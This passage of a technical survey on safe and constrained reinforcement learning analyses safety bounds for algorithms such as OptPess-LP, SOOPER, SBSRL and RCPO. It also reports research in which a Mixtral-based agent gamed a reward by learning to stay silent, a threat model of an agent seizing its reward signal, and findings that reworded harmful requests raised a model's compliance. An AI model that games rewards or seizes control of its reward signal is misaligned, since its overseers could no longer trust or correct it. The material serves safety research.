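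The margin also affects the regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with always running $\pi^*$. With the same probability of at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\xi,\xi^2)}.$$

The average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so the agent approaches the optimal reward no matter how far $\pi^*$ is from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Halving the margin doubles the first term, so the agent needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

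The factor of $1/\xi$ arises because $\pi^*$ often uses the whole cost limit and so fails a test that overestimates its cost. A mixture that runs $\pi^*$ in some episodes and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the rest can pass, since its cost return is the weighted average of theirs. A smaller margin limits the mixture to a smaller share of $\pi^*$. OptPess-LP compensates by adding a large bonus to its reward estimate for rarely tried actions. For the ten-step robot, this bonus is about 100 times the amount the algorithm adds to the cost of the same action.

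Ni and Kamgarpour use mixtures directly. Besides the policy that is safe in every task, they collect near-optimal policies for many sampled tasks in the simulator. On a new task, the agent mixes the safe policy with the others and adjusts the shares as it learns. The robot could use any policy, even an unknown one, in 4.9% of its episodes and keep its expected cost within the limit, because $0.951\times0.9+0.049\times9\approx1.3$. The limit holds only on average over the random choice of policy, so an episode under the unknown policy could still have a cost of 9.

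OptPess-LP can also start without knowing the exact cost return of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as long as that return is below the limit by some margin. The agent first runs $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and averages the observed costs until it has a reliable upper bound below the limit. In the published formula, the error in this average shrinks as episodes get longer, but it should grow, because one early event can change the cost of every later step. A corrected formula would require more episodes, though still fewer than the worst-case bound on the opening phase.

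Yu and colleagues improved these rates in 2024 with an algorithm called DOPE+. OptPess-LP allows for a change of up to $H$ in later costs whenever the model mispredicts the next state, whereas DOPE+ uses the variance of those costs. Bounding the variance separately at each step gives a total of $H^3$ over an episode. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of $2H^2$ on this total by using the fact that the variances from successive steps add up to the variance of the episode's total cost.

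| Algorithm | Episodes spent on the reference | Leading term of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^4S^3A/\xi^2$ | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\xi$ |
| DOPE+ | $H^3S^2A/\xi^2$ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/\xi$ |

No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, even without a cost limit. When the margin is a fixed fraction of the horizon $H$, DOPE+ matches this dependence on $H$.

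The improvement may not help in small problems. The error allowance in DOPE+ includes a term equal to $10^4H^2S^2$ times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. For the ten-step robot, this term alone would make the reference policy fail the test for hundreds of billions of episodes, far longer than under OptPess-LP.

### When no safe policy is known

A companion algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only that some policy is known to have a margin of $\xi$; the policy itself can be unknown. It adjusts a penalty on cost after each episode and uses a cost limit stricter than the real one. The difference between the two limits shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the episode number. The algorithm's total constraint violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes, and its regret has the same leading term as that of OptPess-LP.

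The first episodes have no protection. The penalty starts at zero, so the first policy ignores cost. The algorithm also deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration, so an untried action looks harmless. For the ten-step robot, the stricter limit is below zero for about the first 70 million episodes, so no policy can meet it. The proof allows the worst possible violation in each of about the first 3.4 billion episodes. The total is also a signed sum, so episodes under the limit can offset violations in others.

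Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2025), in *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, prove a similar result for Safe-PSRL, which also needs no known safe policy. The agent starts with a prior distribution over possible transition models and updates it as it learns. In each episode it draws one model from the current distribution, plans as if that model were true, and adjusts its penalty on cost. An earlier version, *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023), gives an unprotected period on the order of $H^3S^2A/\xi^2$ episodes, shorter than that of OptPess-PrimalDual by a factor of $HS$. These bounds are averages over the prior, so the violation could be much larger in an environment to which the prior assigns very low probability.

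Kalagarla and colleagues describe knowledge of a safe policy as an unsatisfactory assumption, while Yu and colleagues consider it necessary. The two positions are compatible because a bound on total violation allows early violations, whereas a limit on every episode does not.

### Handing control to a conservative policy

Counting visits to each state does not work for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead assume that the environment changes smoothly, so that each observation also gives information about nearby states. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative "prior" policy, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the algorithm allows it only if

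$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. It includes a penalty for each step through states and actions where the learned model is uncertain. If the proposal fails, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose that in the discounted warehouse robot example, the estimates are exact and the cautious policy is the prior. Taking the shortcut and then following the prior costs 1.71, so SOOPER blocks a shortcut at the first step. At the fourth step, discounting reduces this cost to 1.25, and SOOPER allows the shortcut if the robot has incurred no cost so far. SaGui also switches to a safe policy during an episode, but it does so only at the first unsafe step, while SOOPER switches based on a prediction.

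The safety theorem assumes that:

- the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise;
- this function and the reward and cost functions cannot change faster than known rates;
- a further known constant limits the complexity of the function, measured by its norm in a space of smooth functions;
- the prior policy satisfies the limit under every model that the agent considers possible at the start;
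- the true function stays within the model's stated error range.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that every episode's policy satisfies the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The switching rule seems to need a further condition when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 1, and the agent can repeatedly take a gamble that costs 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The prior policy never gambles. Even if the agent has perfect knowledge, the rule allows the first gamble because its expected cost is 0.9. If that gamble costs nothing, the rule allows a second. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is then already $0.9+0.5\times0.9=1.35$. The rule tests the expected cost from the current moment onward, so an agent that incurs no cost can take the same risk again. The problem disappears if the starting state is fixed, transitions are deterministic and the prior policy keeps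 control once it takes over, but the theorem allows noise.

SOOPER trains the learner inside the learned model, where each run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned, so it benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can earn more than that estimate. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. Over $N$ episodes, the regret is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics. This bound implies that the average regret per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$.

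The regret theorem also assumes that the optimal policy's cost is strictly below the limit. Such a policy would be optimal even without the limit, by the mixing argument used earlier for the two-distance KL bound. The theorem therefore does not cover problems like the robot's, where the limit changes the best policy.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks. All of them started from the same prior policy, which was trained under slightly wrong dynamics. Each result covers five seeds. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training in every task, and it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that stayed within the limit. It also met the limit when it learned from camera-like images.

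The most demanding test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward and kept its measured cost within the limit throughout learning. These experiments support SOOPER as a practical method, but they do not settle whether the switching rule is safe in general, because a learner will not necessarily exploit the weakness in the gambling example.

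### Requiring safety in many sampled models

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth functions) instead of using a switching rule. It accepts a policy only if the policy's cost return is below a slightly stricter limit in every version. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts every version to fit within the range still consistent with the data, so the test becomes less restrictive as the agent learns.

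Besides a policy with a margin in every plausible model, the safety theorem needs assumptions about noise and smoothness similar to SOOPER's. If one sampled model predicts the true next state to within $\zeta$ in each of $n$ state dimensions, the limit has to be stricter by

$$\Delta_\zeta=\frac{\zeta\sqrt n\,H^2c_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The factor of $H^2$ has the same origin as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the basic KL bound, but here the error is a difference between two models of the environment instead of two policies.

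The number of samples has to be large enough that at least one is probably this accurate:

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

$B$ bounds how far the true dynamics can differ from the agent's initial model, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random sample stays within $\zeta$ of that model in one dimension. With such a sample, there is a probability of at least $1-2\delta$ that every policy the agent runs, including the first, satisfies the constraint limit.

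This number can be very large. For 100-step episodes with four state dimensions, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a noise level of 0.1 and a margin of 10, the accuracy $\zeta$ must be below 0.00005 everywhere. With $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula would require about 1.4 billion samples even if one random sample in twenty stayed that close to the initial model in each dimension. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

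SBSRL also explores differently from SOOPER. It requires each policy to visit states where the model is sufficiently uncertain, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, the agent stops exploring and chooses the best policy it can find. A second theorem shows that exploration stops after a finite number of episodes and that the final reward is nearly optimal among policies the agent can reach from the initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies. The agent may never find a better policy if unsafe policies separate it from the initial safe ones.

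In simulated tests with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode across five seeds and reached nearly optimal reward. A version that tested policies only in the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On a remote-controlled race car, SBSRL started from a policy trained on recorded drives, improved the reward and stayed safe. A version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The car results cover three training runs.

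### Comparing the price with that of a KL bound

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Before the learner acts differently | How far the learner can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic KL bound | Largest cost per step | No wait | Only within a small divergence |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE+ | A finite list of states and actions | Long run of the reference policy | Any safe policy |
| SOOPER | Smooth dynamics with known limits | No fixed wait | Any safe policy in the limit, if the theorems hold |
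| SBSRL | Smooth dynamics and a margin in every plausible model | No fixed wait | Any policy reachable through safe ones |

The KL bound assumes the least about the environment and applies immediately, but its restriction never loosens. OptPess-LP would let the ten-step robot achieve nearly all of the possible improvement in reward, but only after tens of millions of cautious episodes. SOOPER and SBSRL have no separate opening phase because they start with much more prior knowledge. If the smoothness limits they assume are wrong, even their first new policy may be unsafe.

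All of these guarantees require error ranges that contain the true values, and practical versions usually drop this requirement. The DOPE+ experiment ran for 200,000 episodes on a problem with three states and 30 steps. With the theorem's constants, every policy's estimated cost would have been above the limit throughout, so the experiment presumably used smaller constants. Over five runs, DOPE+ never broke the limit and lost less reward than its predecessor, DOPE, but this is evidence about a less cautious algorithm than the one in the proof.

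For larger tasks, SOOPER and SBSRL replace the theoretical model with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and use disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. No theorem ensures that the networks disagree wherever they are wrong, and several can make the same confident mistake about situations missing from their data. SOOPER's switching rule also needs $Q_n$ to be an upper bound on the true cost, but the practical version learns $Q_n$ with a neural network, which can underestimate the cost and so allow a dangerous action. The early cost critics in CPO and similar algorithms have the same weakness.

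## When the reference policy or the environment is not the one assumed

The basic bound,

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar D}{2}},$$

compares a learner with one reference policy, over one distribution of states and in one environment. In practice, an engineer may know the cost of one policy but measure the learner's distance from another. The engineer may also estimate $\bar D$ in situations that the learner will rarely face, or deploy the learner where the same actions have different results. The formula still produces a number in these cases, but the number no longer limits the learner's actual cost.

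### A reference that only imitates a trusted policy

The trusted policy is often the behaviour of a group of people, and nobody can write down the probability of every action they might take. An engineer can train a model to predict their recorded actions and use this imitator as the reference. Similarly, developers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning usually penalise its KL divergence from a base model that has learned to predict human writing.

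Let $\pi_{\text{tr}}$ be the trusted policy and $\pi_{\text{im}}$ the imitator. Training the imitator reduces $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{tr}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{im}})$, because it penalises the imitator for giving low probability to actions the trusted policy takes. A KL limit on the learner $\pi$ keeps $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{im}})$ small. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tr}})$ can still be infinite, however small the other two are.

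Suppose the people who drive the warehouse robot never linger in the unsafe zone, but the imitator gives lingering a probability of 1% because it cannot rule that action out. In the zone, the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the learner sometimes lingers and they never do. Lim and colleagues' smoothed behaviour policy has the same effect, since it gives every untried action a small probability.

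If both divergences are tiny, the two-distance bound still limits the expected cost. But without a finite divergence from $\pi_{\text{tr}}$, the learner is no longer guaranteed to avoid actions that $\pi_{\text{tr}}$ never takes, which matters if a single such action would be catastrophic.

This protection remains even when the KL limit is too large for Pinsker's inequality to be informative. Making an event certain when it has probability $q$ under the reference requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/q)$ nats, so the limit can still exclude behaviour that the reference makes rare enough. If the reference is an imitator that gives forbidden behaviour a moderate probability, the learned policy can adopt that behaviour and stay within the limit.

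### Why more training data may not help

The main theorem from Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It averages the predictions of every model of the people's behaviour that a computer program can express, giving more weight to models that predicted the record well. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so the method favours simpler explanations. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to compute exactly.

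Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, $U$ the learner's utility function and $v$ any value below the highest expected utility available. Let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and let $h$ be the history so far. The theorem states that once $E$ happens, some policy achieves a value above $v$ while its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the learner's life, is at most

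$$\big[k_0+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\pi_{\text{im}}(h)\big)\big]\log 2\;\text{ nats},$$

where $k_0$ is a small constant. (The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.)

For each candidate model, the proof builds a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then follows the high-value policy. The variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, where $\Delta$ is the number of bits in the square brackets, so its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Because $E$ has never happened, the two have made identical predictions, and the data have not changed their relative weights. After $E$, the high-value policy therefore makes up at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's prediction, so the learner can adopt that policy with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats.

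If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the KL divergence is 69 nats. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action, so a policy can change its behaviour completely while its average divergence stays tiny. The whole-trajectory form of the basic bound becomes vacuous at a total of 2 nats. A limit below that total would probably exclude such a policy, so the theorem's warning applies to looser limits.

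The theorem holds however much data the imitator has. More data can only make new events more complex, because the simple ones have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

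The danger also depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues assume that achieving near-maximal utility is harmful, for example because an agent could secure maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal. The same policy would be harmless if high utility meant good behaviour.

They also show that a limit on TV distance would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. Under such a limit, the optimal learner increases the probability only of actions that maximise its utility, even if the trusted policy never takes them. The basic bound converts KL to TV, so it controls expected cost but cannot rule out a particular disaster.

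### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a large language model. In each episode, an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the design of the agent's network kept the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the episode within 10 or 20 nats.

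With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, which counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the limit. After that, Mixtral, the reference policy, predicted that the silence would continue, so further silences added very little KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used almost all of it on the same strategy, with moderate success.

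Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%. Making conversations longer without raising the total allowance reduced the KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word), but empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

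A total KL divergence of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the reference policy does in only one episode out of 22,026. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so they infer, without measuring it, that the agent's divergence from real teachers was more than 10 nats. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator does not rule out. It does not test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple. The results also cover only three agents at each KL allowance, because Cohen and colleagues excluded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

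### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a model only if that model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. Suppose one remaining model predicts that the people leave the zone with probability 0.98 and linger with probability 0.02, while another predicts that they always leave. The imitator gives leaving probability 0.98 and lingering probability 0. With the remaining probability of 0.02, it asks a person for help.

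If $\alpha$ is less than $\omega$ times the initial weight of the true model, that model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\omega$. The imitator's probabilities then never exceed the trusted policy's, which gives

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{im}})\;\ge\;D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tr}}).$$

A policy that stays within a KL limit relative to the imitator then also stays within the same limit relative to the people being imitated. The learner may also have to ask for help, because sometimes no action has a finite divergence.

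Requests for help become rarer, in that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, but there can still be many. If the probability at step $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps. The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible start. Where a catastrophe is possible, though, they would not rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible explanations of the data.

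Here, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands for two policies in the basic bound. $J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cost of the people's behaviour, while $\bar D$ is the distance from the imitator, the policy trained to copy them. Measuring the imitator's cost return corrects the bound on expected cost, but the measurement can miss behaviour that is rare under the imitator and becomes common under the learner.

A better test for such behaviour is to search the original recordings for the learner's habits. Suppose the learner does something in every episode, and an engineer finds no example of it in 66,000 independent recordings. Then, with 95% confidence, the people recorded do it less than once in 22,000 episodes, so the learner's KL divergence from them is at least 10 nats.

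### A penalty measured under a different prompt

Even when the reference is known exactly, a KL limit constrains the policy only in situations where the algorithm measures the divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for language models trained to reason step by step. Its unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that another model judges to give substantive help.

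Here the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The basic bound applies with $c_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0$. If $R$ is the unsafe rate and $\pi_0$ the model before training,

$$|R(\pi)-R(\pi_0)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\bar D}{2}}.$$

This limits only how far the unsafe rate can move from the original model's. If the original model is unsafe 15% of the time and $\bar D$ is 0.02 nats, the new rate is between 5% and 25%.

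During training, Latif and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed it for testing because users of a freely available model may not include it. The KL penalty was therefore based on responses with the instruction and did not limit divergence without it. In principle, a model could incur no penalty by matching the original exactly when the instruction is present, yet comply with every harmful request when it is absent.

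The bound was weak even for prompts with the instruction. The recorded divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token on average, and responses averaged 750 to 800 tokens. That gives a total of up to about 1.5 nats per response, which allows a change of 87 percentage points. Treating the per-token average as the total would wrongly limit the change to about 3 points. The total is only a rough guide, because the token sampling method biased the divergence estimate.

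The main experiment started from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. One version was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Another used evolution strategies, which test random changes to the model's weights and move towards those that earn more reward. A third, called ESPG, also pulled the weights back towards their original values. Latif and colleagues tested each version without the safety instruction on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

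| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |

GRPO had the highest average reward during training, when the instruction was present, but without the instruction its unsafe rate was about the same as the original model's. The results therefore do not show a KL penalty allowing a model to become more dangerous.

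Pulling the weights back limits movement regardless of the prompt, and ESPG's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower than that of otherwise identical training without the pull. But bounding the unsafe rate from a distance between weights requires a constant that Latif and colleagues did not estimate. The comparison with GRPO is less direct, because GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and the other methods on 30. Each version was also trained only once, and the same judge model supplied both the training reward and the test results.

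Format alone can affect how often a model gives unsafe answers. In a separate test, Latif and colleagues ran four sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode off and on, without changing any weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the most affected model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the least affected, though the smallest increase was not statistically significant. Rewording requests had a larger effect. One small model complied with 13% of the original requests and 92% under the most effective rewording, according to a different judge.

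$\bar D$ has changed because the original average covers prompts from training instead of prompts from use. $J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ may also be wrong if it was measured in the training format. To check both, an engineer can generate responses from the original and trained models in the format that users will see. To estimate $\bar D$, the engineer computes the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's for each complete response from the trained model, then averages the results. Judging both sets of responses measures the unsafe rates directly. In this experiment, direct measurement gave the change in the unsafe rate to within about two percentage points, far more precisely than the KL bound could.

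### The same actions in a changed environment

An unchanged policy can become unsafe if the environment changes. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps following its cautious policy, but the floor of the unsafe zone becomes slippery and half of the robot's attempts to leave fail. Its chance of staying in the zone for another step rises from 10% to 55%, and its cost return rises from 0.9 to 1.51. This exceeds the limit of 1.3 by 0.21, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is still zero.

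The reference policy's cost return $J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which an engineer measured on the dry floor, has changed, and the safety margin $\xi$ has fallen from 0.4 to −0.21. The basic bound becomes valid again if the engineer measures this return on the new floor and averages $\bar D$ over the states the reference policy visits there.

An engineer who knows what might have changed can test for that change directly, which can be quicker than measuring the cost return. The cautious policy stays within the limit until about 38% of attempts to leave fail. Seven successful exits in a row would rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, and collecting them takes about 80 steps on a dry floor. However, measuring the cost return also detects changes that nobody expected.

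Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, instead prepare for such changes before deployment. They specify a set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics and require the policy to meet its constraint under all of them. For costs, the requirement is

$$J_C^{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_C^{p}(\pi)\;\le\;d,$$

where $J_C^p$ is the cost return under dynamics $p$. (They write the constraint as a minimum on a benefit, which is equivalent.)

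Comparing two policies is harder here because their worst-case dynamics may differ. Let $p'$ be the worst dynamics for the new policy. The old policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost under $p'$, so the increase in worst-case cost from the old policy to the new one is at most the increase under $p'$. Both costs in that comparison use the same dynamics, so the bound from CPO applies.

The algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), cannot calculate $p'$ before it has chosen the new policy, so it uses the worst dynamics for the current one. It then follows the two steps of the earlier projection method, with a trust region of size $\delta$, but uses the worst-case reward and cost. If the current policy meets the robust limit, the next one satisfies

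$$J_C^{\text{worst}}(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\epsilon_p+\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{3\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ is the error from finding the worst dynamics only approximately, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. $M$ is the largest ratio between how often the current policy visits a state under any two dynamics in the set. As in CPO, $\varepsilon$ is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state, here under its own worst dynamics. Costs lie between 0 and 1.

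This is much looser than CPO's bound. Suppose $\mathcal P$ contains every floor on which at most half of the robot's attempts to leave fail. The best policy within the robust limit never lingers and takes the shortcut about 9% of the time. For this policy, $M$ is about 1.7, and with $\delta=0.01$ the bound allows more than 500 of extra cost, even if $\varepsilon$ and $\epsilon_p$ are zero. The robot's cost return cannot exceed 9 under any policy, so $\delta$ would have to be about $2\times10^{-6}$ nats or less for the bound to be informative.

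The theorem guarantees a finite $M$ only if the agent can start in every state, including dangerous ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues object to a similar assumption in other work on safe learning.

RCPO also bounds the violation when the current policy is over the limit. This bound replaces $\delta$ with $\delta+\kappa+M'\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence needed to return to the limit and $M'$ is an unspecified constant. The last term corrects the projection method's bound, which uses only $\delta+\kappa$. As printed, however, the cost constraint in RCPO's second step omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as does the projection method's.

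Protecting against a slippery floor reduces the robot's reward when the floor is dry, from 1.44 for the best policy designed for a dry floor to 0.84 for the best robust policy. A larger set $\mathcal P$ covers more possible changes but generally requires a more cautious policy.

Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems and one task that needed neural networks, mainly against the projection method, which ignores changes in the environment. In a gambling game, the coin normally landed heads 60% of the time, and the set of possible dynamics had a KL radius of 0.1. Measured in nats, that radius includes coins that land heads only 38% of the time. RCPO met its constraint throughout training, while the projection method did not. On a small icy grid, RCPO was again the only method to meet the constraint, and it earned more reward than the projection method. In the third problem, an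 agent moved along a chain of 40 positions, and every method met the constraint. These results are averages over five runs.

The neural-network task was point-mass Gather with random noise added to the environment. RCPO earned much more reward than CPO and the projection method, and its trained policy met the constraint. These tests suggest that planning for the worst case helps even though the theorem's bound is loose. The guarantee still applies only if the real dynamics are in $\mathcal P$, and robustness in training cannot establish that.
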